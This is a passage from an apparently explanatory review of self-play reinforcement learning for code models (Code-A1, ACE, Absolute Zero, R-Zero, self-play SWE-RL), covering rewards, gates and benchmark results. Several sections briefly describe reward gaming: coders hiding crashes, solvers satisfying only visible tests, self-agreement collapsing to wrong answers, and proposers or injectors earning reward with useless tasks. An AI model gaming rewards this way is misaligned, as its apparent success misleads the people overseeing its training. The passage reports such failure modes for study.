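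Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book", a store of the tests that the coder has failed on each problem. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on stored and new tests. The other half of the test writer's reward depends on whether the new tests are harder than the stored ones:

difficulty score = (pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1) / 2

If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, the coder's reward is 0.6 and the test writer's difficulty score is 0.7. If the new tests are easier than the stored ones, the difficulty score falls below 0.5.

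The stored tests play a similar role to the old champions in Digital Red Queen, since the coder loses reward if it repeats earlier failures. However, Code-A1 removes a test once enough programs have passed it, so this protection is temporary. Without the stored tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder's average score fell from 56.95% to 55.78%. When the test writer could not read the programs, the score fell to 55.00%.

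### Did Code-A1 beat fixed tests?

Code-A1 produced slightly better coders and clearly better test writers than training on fixed tests did. The coder scores below are average success rates on three benchmarks. The test-writer scores multiply the percentage of correct tests by the share of small, deliberately introduced faults the tests catch. Under "fixed tests", the coder was rewarded for passing those tests, while the test writer learned to imitate them.

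| Role and model size | Before training | Fixed tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| Coder, 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| Coder, 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |
| Test writer, 1.5 billion | 3.63 | 4.35 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Test writer, 3 billion | 8.91 | 8.53 | 15.09 | 15.29 |
| Test writer, 7 billion | 14.72 | 14.60 | 19.52 | 19.74 |

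The coder trained against a test writer scores at most about one point higher than a coder trained on fixed tests, and only 0.35 points higher for the largest model. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the training problems come from KodCode, which is described as synthetic in its title. The comparison may therefore not show how Code-A1 compares with training on careful human-written tests.

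The test writers improved much more. In one example, a program that finds triplets of numbers with a given sum passed all the fixed tests but listed the same triplet twice when numbers repeated. The trained test writer exposed this fault by testing the program on the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. A single model in both roles wrote tests almost as well, so most of the gain did not depend on using separate models or on reading the programs.

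In another experiment, Wang, Yan and colleagues froze tests from the finished test writer and used them to train a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder. It scored 56.75%, compared with 56.23% with the original fixed tests and 56.95% in the full contest. Most of the contest's small gain over the original tests therefore came from having better tests, and very little from changing them during training.

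The training runs lasted only 111 steps, or three passes through 9,688 problems. The coder was first tested against stored tests at step 38, after the first pass had filled the store. The runs were too short to show whether the test writer would keep producing useful tests after a fixed set had saturated.

### ACE: searching for crashes

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) argues that ordinary generated tests lose their value as the coder improves. A model can write a complete test only when it can work out the correct output, and a competent coder probably handles most of those cases already. The ACE system therefore asks the test writer for inputs without expected outputs and looks for programs that crash or run too long.

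In ACE, one model is both the coder and the test writer. For each problem, it writes 16 programs and 16 inputs. An input counts as good if some programs fail on it and others finish normally, and as bad if all of them finish normally. ACE discards inputs on which every program fails, because they may break the problem's rules. Training then makes the model more likely to write good inputs and less likely to write bad ones.

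This avoids wrong expected outputs, but a program can finish normally and still give the wrong answer, as Program B in the earlier example does on a list of negative numbers. ACE therefore also uses fixed tests. A program must pass at least 80% of them and finish normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs before the coder can learn from it, and ACE keeps no more than two of the 16 programs. Huang and colleagues correctly say that the method needs no ground-truth code, but it does need ground-truth tests. They also warn that a coder could learn to hide crashes by catching every error instead of fixing the cause.

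After five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. A 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 23.2% to 29.3% on CodeContests and from 30.4% to 38.9% on LiveCodeBench. Huang and colleagues also report better results than CURE's models in most comparisons, but their scores for CURE are hard to trust. They report 33.2% on LiveCodeBench for CURE's 4-billion-parameter model, while Wang, Yang and colleagues reported 74.9% for the same model on the same version of the benchmark. Differences in prompts or length limits might explain this gap, but it is far larger than the difference between the methods.

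Replacing the trained test writer with a random one lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%, which suggests that deliberately difficult inputs help. The full method scored 46.7% in the main results, so these two scores are informative only relative to each other. No reported variant used fixed tests alone, so the value of adding crash-seeking inputs is uncertain. Progress levelled off after four or five rounds, which means ACE may delay saturation but did not prevent it.

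### Training without reference answers

CURE and ACE depend on existing tests during training, while UTRL and Code-A1 depend on reference solutions. This dependence is easy to overlook because a trained test writer may need only a problem description. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting what a method uses during training separately from what it uses to write tests afterwards.

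More recent work has not settled whether such references are necessary. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez, 2026) keeps them because a model that writes both the code and the tests can drift toward trivial tests that nearly every program passes. The method rewards a test by how much its results reveal about which programs are correct, with correctness judged by ground truth. It raised average success rates by 5.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

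*ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a coder and a test writer without reference solutions or existing tests, using only the results of running generated programs on generated tests. It first removes problems that are too easy or too hard to give informative results. The test writer starts out weak, so its training objective changes gradually to make its tests more valid and better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

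Agreement between programs and tests does not prove that either is correct. In the largest-number example, program A passes only Test 1 and program B passes only Test 2, so without the labels, the two pairs look alike. A larger sample would help only if the model wrote programs and tests like A and Test 1 more often than ones like B and Test 2. If it usually made B's mistake, choosing the most common answer would reinforce that mistake.

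## Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own coding problems, and why such training stalls

A test writer such as the one in Code-A1 still needs a supply of problems and a correct solution to each. A model that writes its own programs needs neither, because running a program shows what it outputs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model this way, without any collection of problems. A single model both proposes and solves the problems, so they can get harder as it improves. Later studies found that this kind of training tends to stall, sometimes while the solve rate still looks good.

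### One program, three kinds of problem

Each problem starts from a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Take a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 4 + 16 = 20, which gives three possible problems:

| Type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | What the Python interpreter checks |
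|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the list 1, 2, 3, 4 | The output | Whether the answer equals 20 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | An input | Whether the program returns 20 for that input |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Whether it gives the right outputs for other, hidden inputs |

Abduction problems often have several right answers. The lists [2, 4] and [−2, 4, 7] also produce 20, and the interpreter accepts them because it compares only outputs.

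An induction problem might show that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20 and [5] gives 0, with the hint "combine the even numbers". A program that ignores the hint, doubles the total of any list longer than one number and returns 0 otherwise would match both examples. It would fail on the hidden list [6, 1], returning 14 instead of 36.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter supplies the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The interpreter runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing or gives different outputs. A filter also rejects programs that use certain packages that could damage the system.

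Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. After that, they gave the proposer a few problems the model had written earlier and instructed it to write something different.

### The proposer's reward

The proposer earns a reward only when the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others:

proposer reward = 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − solve rate

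The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver gets two of eight attempts right, 0.25 if it gets six right, and zero if it gets all or none right. Invalid proposals incur a penalty.

The formula pays most for problems that the solver almost never solves, but aiming for those is risky, because a small sample of attempts may contain no success at all. With eight independent attempts at a problem whose true solve rate is s, the average reward is

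(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸

The proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver's success rate, s, is about 26%. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all succeed or all fail, but at that rate only about 9% of groups would do so. A proposer that maximizes its expected reward therefore also supplies problems from which GRPO could learn.

Absolute Zero uses a method related to GRPO that compares each reward with the average for the same role and problem type, not with other attempts at the same problem. When every attempt solves a problem, the rewards can therefore still change the weights, but they don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

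### Results on coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one general and one specialised in code. The table compares each with the strongest alternative they list that was trained from the same starting model. The coding score is the average of three benchmarks, the mathematics score is the average of six, and the overall score is the average of those two scores.

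| Starting model and training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder, about 22,000 coding examples | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General model, before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, about 57,000 mathematics examples | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

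The Absolute Zero paper emphasises that its best model beat the previous best overall score by 1.8 points, 50.4 against 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. Among models that began from the general version, the one trained on existing mathematics problems finished 1.8 points ahead of Absolute Zero. It is still remarkable that practice on self-written Python problems brought a model so close and raised mathematics scores so much.

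The coding gains were smaller and less even. The code model improved by 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench but by only 3.0 and 0.3 points on the other two benchmarks. Larger models gained more overall (5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion), but the extra gain from 3 to 14 billion was all in mathematics. The coding gains at the three sizes were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points.

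Training the proposer also contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and asked the current model for problems, the general model's overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. One AIME question changes the overall score by almost 0.3 points, so the gap equals about five questions. Dropping induction problems, or not showing the proposer its earlier problems, lowered the score to 43.8. A varied supply of problems seems to have mattered more than the proposer's reward.

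*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) compares the released Absolute Zero code model with one trained on fixed tests, using 216 LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. The Absolute Zero model solved 17.5% of them in one attempt, up from 13.6% before training. The same starting model reached 18.9% after training on 601 older LiveCodeBench problems with their fixed tests. The comparison slightly favours the paper's own runs, because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the evaluation problems. Even so, the results don't show that self-written problems taught the model more than a few hundred existing ones.

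### Does a 50% solve rate work better?

GRPO's updates are largest when half the attempts succeed, so rewarding the proposer for hitting that rate is an obvious refinement. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried it on Absolute Zero itself, using code models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their modified reward for problems with mixed results was

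proposer reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 0.5|

A problem solved in four of eight attempts now earned a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, while one solved in two of eight earned 0.5 instead of 0.75. Final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward. The difference is too small to show that a 50% target lowers accuracy, but the change clearly did not produce the expected gain.

The proposer set harder problems as training progressed. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and had both the original and the trained 7-billion-parameter models attempt each one eight times. Problems from later stages had lower solve rates.

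On coding and mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better than the original models when allowed few attempts per problem, but the original models did slightly better when allowed many. The original models' advantage was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Absolute Zero mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

Chae and colleagues go further and argue that self-play cannot take a model beyond what its starting version could do. A limited number of attempts can't establish such a ceiling, because they would probably miss a solution that appears only once in a million attempts.

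A more practical warning is that the models' entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, fell during training. In the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed higher when the proposer was no longer trained.

### Which problems enter training

Self-play can also fail much more abruptly. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the reward from the gate, the check that admits new problems to training. The study used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, Absolute Zero's deduction problem. Its strict gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

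They also varied how the solver earned its reward. In some runs the interpreter checked each answer, and in others an answer's reward was the share of the 16 attempts that agreed with it, whether or not it was right. They measured the solve rate for the proposer's reward against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

They repeated the runs in a toy language with 15 operators, where every accepted program returns exactly one whole number. The last two columns give final accuracy.

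| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
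| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned, and every run without it collapsed. The choice of reward mattered much less. Even a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself reached 67% with the gate on.

Without the gate, that solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all 16 attempts agree, each one earns the full reward and the group provides no training signal, so nothing corrects a shared mistake. Within about 200 steps, the solver was earning nearly the maximum reward with almost no correct answers.

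Solvers checked by the interpreter failed for a different reason. The proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python happened to store a set, so there was no single right answer to learn. The toy language cannot express such programs, and in that language, solvers checked by the interpreter stayed close to their starting accuracy even without a gate.

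Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried was enough without the gate. This holds for Python, but the toy language shows that a separate gate is unnecessary when the language itself rules out ambiguous problems and the interpreter checks the answers.

In further runs, they let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the gate and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own claims. Accuracy was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% at a 5% leak and 65.1% at 20%, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. Problems appeared much earlier in the training data, where the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at a 5% leak. The collapse was also slow to appear in a broader average over several kinds of task, which at a 40% leak was 32.9%, still slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

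Absolute Zero already has a strict gate, since it runs every program twice. The gate probably explains why training was stable, but it does not prevent a plateau. With the gate fully on and the interpreter checking every answer, Pu and colleagues' model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was contributing new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps.

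In a run that used an equally strict gate but rewarded agreement, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering training by the late stages. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to proposals of unsuitable difficulty. Letting some rejected programs through did not help.

### Valid problems that teach very little

A problem can pass every check, have a suitable solve rate and still be useless. The best evidence comes from formal proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They aimed to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote a related theorem meant to be easier.

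When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, its theorems degenerated. Eventually, more than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions of the proposed theorems grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had far more solvable theorems to train on than in the full method, yet it proved fewer of the targets. Lean checked every proof, so wrong answers can't explain this result.

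The remedy was to add a guide, a third copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and its clarity. The proposer's reward became

proposer reward = solve-rate reward × guide's score

The solve-rate reward resembles Absolute Zero's, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of each batch. With the guide, the new theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets. Curves fitted to the results predict that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. This measured gain of 1.6 points is modest, since Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

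Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. With both the targets and the guide removed, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems. The full method's predicted final score was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. All these figures are for theorems used in training, and there is no separate test on new ones.

Leaving the proposer untrained avoided the degenerate theorems, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer could write, and the number of useful ones fell. With a different training method, the solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so most theorems had a solve rate of 0 or 1 and gave the proposer no reward.

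Bailey and colleagues suggest that a coding version could have the proposer write a problem and its unit tests. That would be harder than in Lean because the tests could be wrong, whereas a Lean theorem's statement already determines what counts as a proof.

Jana and colleagues tried a similar idea in code, building on Absolute Zero. They chose 146 LiveCodeBench problems that their earlier models had failed to solve in 100 attempts. The proposer is given one of these and writes an easier variant, which must have a solve rate between 30% and 70%. It then writes a harder version of that variant, with a solve rate between 10% and 50%. In one case, the original problem is to find how far a man in iron armour can move around a grid of magnets. The easier variant is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the harder one allows diagonal connections.

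The guided model solved 18.3% of the 216 later problems in one attempt, compared with 17.5% for Absolute Zero. With 20 attempts per problem, the figures were 33.7% and 31.2%. The guided model roughly matched the model trained on existing problems with fixed tests, which scored 18.9% and 33.1%. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 19.9% and 34.5%.

Across three training runs, the guided method also solved 11 of the 146 hard problems at least once, while Absolute Zero solved none. This comparison favors the guided method, because a problem was included only if Absolute Zero failed it. The guided method solved some of the 11 at one checkpoint but failed them at the next. The overall benchmark scores are better evidence, and they show that guidance helped a little.

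### Loss of variety

Most of the remaining evidence on repetition comes from mathematics and from a system called R-Zero, which trains a separate proposer and solver. It rewards the proposer when the solver's answers are about evenly split, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell back to 42.9. The share of questions that repeated earlier ones, as judged by another model, rose from 71% to 84%.

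R-Zero penalises repeated wording within a batch, but this misses questions that reuse the same algebra in different words, such as a question about chickens and rabbits that later reappears as one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse therefore translates each question into a short program that solves it and compares that program with those for earlier questions. The average score reached 52.6 in the fifth round.

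*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of R-Zero's narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, and that measures of surface wording did not detect it. The paper's remedy is to block a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch so that it cannot settle on one template. Blocking 25% raised the average mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 39.4 to 43.8. The same setting lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it by one point.

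Some of R-Zero's decline may not carry over to code. By the last round, only about a third of the proposer's own answers were correct, and R-Zero has no interpreter to correct them. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by running code in an interpreter to get the right answers.

Repetition is more likely to carry over, since both systems reward the proposer mainly for the solve rate. Jana and colleagues saw it in code, where some runs lost variety until the team rejected proposals too similar to earlier ones. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposer in Absolute Zero itself tends toward trivial problems resembling a function that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues also describe more varied proposals, from string manipulation to finding the area of a triangle, so the drift was not complete.

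### Why a steady solve rate is not enough

A proposer can earn rewards without teaching the solver anything new. Suppose it reuses the program that adds up the squares of even numbers, this time with a list of 30 four-digit numbers. The solver follows the program's logic correctly but makes an arithmetic error in half its attempts. The problem is valid, the interpreter can compute the answer, and the proposer earns a reward of 0.5. GRPO would treat the correct and wrong attempts just as it would if the problem had required a new algorithm. The proposer can then change the numbers and earn the reward again.

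Liu and colleagues make this idea precise by asking how briefly a learner with limited size and computing time could describe the training data:

shortest description = the patterns the learner can find + the details it cannot predict

They measure what there is to learn by the length of the first part. A thousand new lists of random numbers contain plenty of unpredictable detail but hardly any new patterns. The measure also depends on the learner, so a once-useful problem can become useless after the model has learned its pattern. Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop will eventually run short of new patterns to learn, so a model should draw on outside material suited to its current ability.

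This shortage does not show up in solve rates. R-Diverse kept them between 47% and 51% in all five rounds, yet at the end the judge still counted 53% of its questions as repeats.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for longer, training a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. This measure of novelty fell to zero in the third round. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in the fourth and later declined. The variation in rewards, without which a group of answers gives no training signal, rose and fell throughout, so the signal continued after learning stopped and gave no warning of the decline.

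## Self-play SWE-RL: one model injects bugs and repairs them

Absolute Zero's problems are short programs, and their variety is limited to what the model writes. Real software projects are far more varied, and breaking one is an easy way to make a task with a known answer, because the original code is a correct repair. Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) trains a single language model as both an injector, which plants a bug in a real repository, and a solver, which tries to repair it. Reinforcement learning updates the same weights in both roles. Wei and colleagues compared SSR with ordinary training on human-written issues and tests, starting from the same model.

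### From repository to bug

SSR starts with a Docker image, a packaged copy of a repository and the other software it needs to run. The injector has to find out for itself which programming language the project uses, where its tests are and how to run them, by exploring with a command line and an editor.

Suppose the repository is Django, whose username check once accepted names with an invisible line break at the end. The following bug is invented, but the steps follow one of the sets of instructions that Wei and colleagues gave the model:

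1. The injector searches the project's history for past repairs and finds the one that fixed the username check, along with a change that made the login form remove stray spaces.
2. It finds tests that cover this code, works out the command that runs them and saves the command as a script. All the selected tests must pass.
3. It writes a parser, a small program that turns the printed test results into a list of which tests passed and which failed.
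4. It undoes both changes, which are in different files, and confirms that some of the tests now fail.
5. It deletes the lines in those tests that check for line breaks and stray spaces, so the tests pass again despite the bug.

The deleted lines later serve as the task description, because restoring them specifies what the repaired code must do. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the bug is in Prophet, a forecasting library, and the description is a single line checking that a table of model parameters has 200 rows and 25 columns.

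Under a second set of instructions, the injector removes large pieces of code or the contents of whole files. With either method, the project must still run. Otherwise a trivial syntax error would make every test fail, and the solver would learn little from fixing it.

SSR needs no human-written issues, but step 2 still depends on the tests people wrote for the project, so a project with poor tests gives the injector little to work with.

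### Checking the bug

Before the solver sees a bug, SSR runs the injector's files through a series of checks:

- The selected test files exist in the original repository and include every test file that the injector weakened.
- The parser reliably converts the test output into a list of results.
- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug changes enough files.
- Enough of the tests that passed on the original code fail on the broken code.
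- Some of the failing tests pass once the injector has weakened them.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug.

The last check restores one file at a time. In the Django example, SSR would restore the username file, leave the login form broken and run the original tests. The line-break test would pass, which confirms that the username file is part of the bug. If the injector had changed only a comment in the second file to reach the minimum number of files, restoring that file would not make any failing test pass, and SSR would reject the bug.

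The same check also rejects some good bugs. Suppose the injector removes a function from one file and the code that calls it from another, and every failing test needs both. Restoring either file alone leaves all the tests failing, so SSR discards the bug. SSR therefore keeps a bug that spans several files only if restoring each file alone would fix at least one failing test. This is a significant restriction because real tasks often need coordinated changes.

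### Repairing it

The solver receives the broken repository with the weakened tests in place. SSR first deletes the project's version history so the solver can't look up the correct code there. The prompt uses the same template for every bug. It includes a statement that someone is improving the test suite, followed by the test lines to put back. The solver must write code that passes them without failing other relevant tests.

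Wei and colleagues also tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary language, as a user reporting a problem would. The descriptions tended to copy the tests, make little sense or resemble one another. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited language ability and a reward that did not encourage quality or variety.

When the solver finishes, SSR restores the selected test files to their original versions and then runs the test script, so the solver gains nothing by editing those files to make the tests pass. The solver's reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise, the same pass-or-fail signal as in ordinary unit-test training.

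Showing the solver the missing test lines avoids a common fault of human-made tasks, where the tests require a detail that the issue never mentions. It also makes it easier for the solver to write code that satisfies only those tests. Wei and colleagues did not observe the solver doing this, but they suggest hiding some of the tests in future versions.

### Failed repairs become new bugs

Suppose the solver repairs the login form but trims the line break from the username before the check. The original test expects Django to reject such a name, but Django now accepts the trimmed version, so the attempt fails. SSR can then use the failed code as the starting point of a new task with the same tests. The solver introduced the new task's bug while trying to write correct code, much as a programmer might.

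Wei and colleagues call bugs made from failed repairs higher-order bugs. They added these bugs because ordinary bugs seldom consist of a missing function, and a solver that only rebuilds missing code practises a narrow kind of editing. SSR reuses a failed repair only once, since further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. Their ablations removed or replaced parts of the system, but none tested SSR without higher-order bugs, so it is unclear how much these bugs help.

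### The injector's reward

An invalid bug earns the injector −1. For a valid bug, the solver typically makes eight attempts, and the reward depends on the solve rate s:

injector reward = −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.125 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 7 | −0.575 |
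| 8 | −0.8 |

The injector receives a reward of only 0.1 for a bug that half the attempts repair, although an even split gives the solver the largest GRPO update. Wei and colleagues adapted the formula from Absolute Zero. For valid bugs, SSR's reward is 1.8 times Absolute Zero's, minus 0.8. This change matters only for how valid bugs compare with invalid ones. A valid bug that no attempt can repair earns slightly more than an invalid one, so the injector gets some credit for passing the checks.

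The same scaling gives the injector's expected reward for a valid bug. If each of eight independent attempts succeeds with probability p, Absolute Zero's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. Multiplying by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

The slope of R is zero when 8(1 − p)^7 = 1, which gives p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26, as for Absolute Zero. Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2. The difference hardly matters because the curve is nearly flat here, with an expected reward of 0.34 at a solve rate of 20%, 0.37 at 26% and 0.36 at 30%. The reward drops to 0.05 at 10% and 0.09 at 50%.

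### Results against human-made tasks

Wei and colleagues trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, starting from a version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A standard run used 512 Nvidia H100 processors, with 448 generating attempts and 64 updating the weights. It lasted 150 steps and covered about 2.5 billion tokens (small pieces of text).

The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with one attempt per task. Both benchmarks describe tasks in ordinary language, while the self-made bugs came with no such descriptions, so the model had learned more than how to handle SSR's own prompt. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) later reran SSR and reported a gain of 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified over three rounds.

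SSR stayed ahead of a baseline trained on human-made tasks on both benchmarks throughout training. This comparison is more informative than SSR's gain over the starting model. The baseline started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps, with the same settings and Docker images. It also received issue descriptions and the matching tests, while SSR received only the images. Wei and colleagues plot both models' scores but do not state the margin in numbers. It is smaller than SSR's gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points, which are over the starting model.

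That advantage is also less certain. Wei and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 2% for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. The 10.4-point gain is about five times that, but a lead of two or three points at a single checkpoint could easily be chance. A consistent lead on two benchmarks is better evidence, though successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. The 2% covers only the evaluation, and repeating the training could give a somewhat different result.

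### Why might self-made bugs work better?

SSR's endless supply of tasks probably does not explain its lead. *Code execution for Code World Model training*, by McMilin (2026), one of SSR's developers, reports 12,600 human-made training tasks. Eight attempts at each would make 100,800 attempts, which would fit into 2.5 billion tokens only if they averaged less than about 25,000 tokens. The limit for one attempt was 131,072. The baseline therefore had little time to use up its tasks, especially since the developers had already removed those that were too easy. The experiment ended too soon to test whether self-made bugs remain useful after a fixed set has saturated.

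More accurate rewards are a likelier explanation. McMilin notes that human-made tests can reject correct repairs, which should happen less often when the solver sees the missing test lines. As injector, the model also practises exploring unfamiliar projects and running their tests, whereas the baseline practises only repairs.

Human selection also affected SSR's training more than the phrase "no human-labelled data" might suggest. Because both models used the same images, SSR worked in repositories that already had suitable issues and tests. McMilin reports that Meta had built about 35,000 repositories, largely by reusing the scripts that projects run to test each new change automatically. Some of these repositories have no issues that can be turned into training tasks. SSR could in principle train on those too, which may be its greatest practical advantage, but this comparison did not test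 that.

### Which parts of the system mattered

For the ablations, Wei and colleagues scored each version on all 1,231 tasks from the two benchmarks combined.

One version trained only on repairs, using a fixed, deduplicated set of valid, solvable bugs from early self-play runs. It did worse than full SSR. This is close to a direct comparison of fixed and evolving tasks, because the model planted the bugs in both versions. However, the repair-only version also didn't train on planting bugs, and Wei and colleagues think that training teaches the model a good deal. A run that kept generating new bugs but trained only on the repairs would separate the two effects. In Absolute Zero, the equivalent change lowered the overall score only slightly.

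Another version trained only on injecting bugs, and its benchmark performance got worse. Practice at injecting bugs may help a model that is also learning to repair them, but it can't replace practice at repairing them.

The injector's instructions also affected how much the solver learned. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned the least from these. Asking it to remove substantial code worked better, and mixing removals with reversals of past changes to the project worked best. Much of the useful variety therefore came from people's instructions and the projects' histories, not from reinforcement learning alone.

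The most surprising result is that using the solve rate to match bugs to the solver's ability had almost no measurable effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the injector's reward with +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, benchmark performance hardly changed.

They suggest that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about how to improve a bug. This is plausible because the noise is large. At the ideal solve rate of 26%, chance alone gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.44, while moving to a solve rate of 50% lowers the average reward by only 0.28. The injector would need many comparable bugs to detect that difference, but its bugs come from different projects and vary in many other ways.

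Validity is much easier to learn because the checks produce a clear result that depends on the injector's own work. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised a bug generator's validity score from 0.32 to 0.79.

Bugs that are too easy or too hard may also do little harm, since they waste computing time but don't teach the solver anything false. Even with the simpler reward, the injector keeps changing because it shares the solver's weights. Wei and colleagues argue that this is enough to make the tasks adapt to the model's ability. A model that understands a project better can presumably break it in subtler ways, but the ablation measured benchmark scores, so it does not show whether the bugs became harder.

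### Why this game is not like chess

Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Because the rules are fixed, a player can win more often against a given opponent only by playing better against them. Wei and colleagues expect extensive self-play in games like this to reach superhuman skill, given enough computing power and a large enough model. Players in zero-sum games can still cycle through strategies without improving overall, as some of the Core War programs did, but neither player gains by making the game meaningless.

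SSR's rewards are nearly zero-sum when some attempts to fix a bug succeed and others fail. If s is the fraction that succeed, the solver's average reward is 2s − 1 and the injector's is 1 − 1.8s, which add up to only 0.2s. An easier bug raises the solver's reward and lowers the injector's by nearly the same amount. But if every attempt fails, both are penalized, with −1 for the solver and −0.8 for the injector. McMilin calls the game "not necessarily zero-sum" because the injector does best when a bug is barely solvable.

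This creates a problem that chess does not have. The injector's reward is highest when about a quarter of the solver's attempts succeed, whatever the reason. If the injector can keep the solve rate there without setting useful tasks, the reward does not favour useful ones. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe two ways a capable injector could do this.

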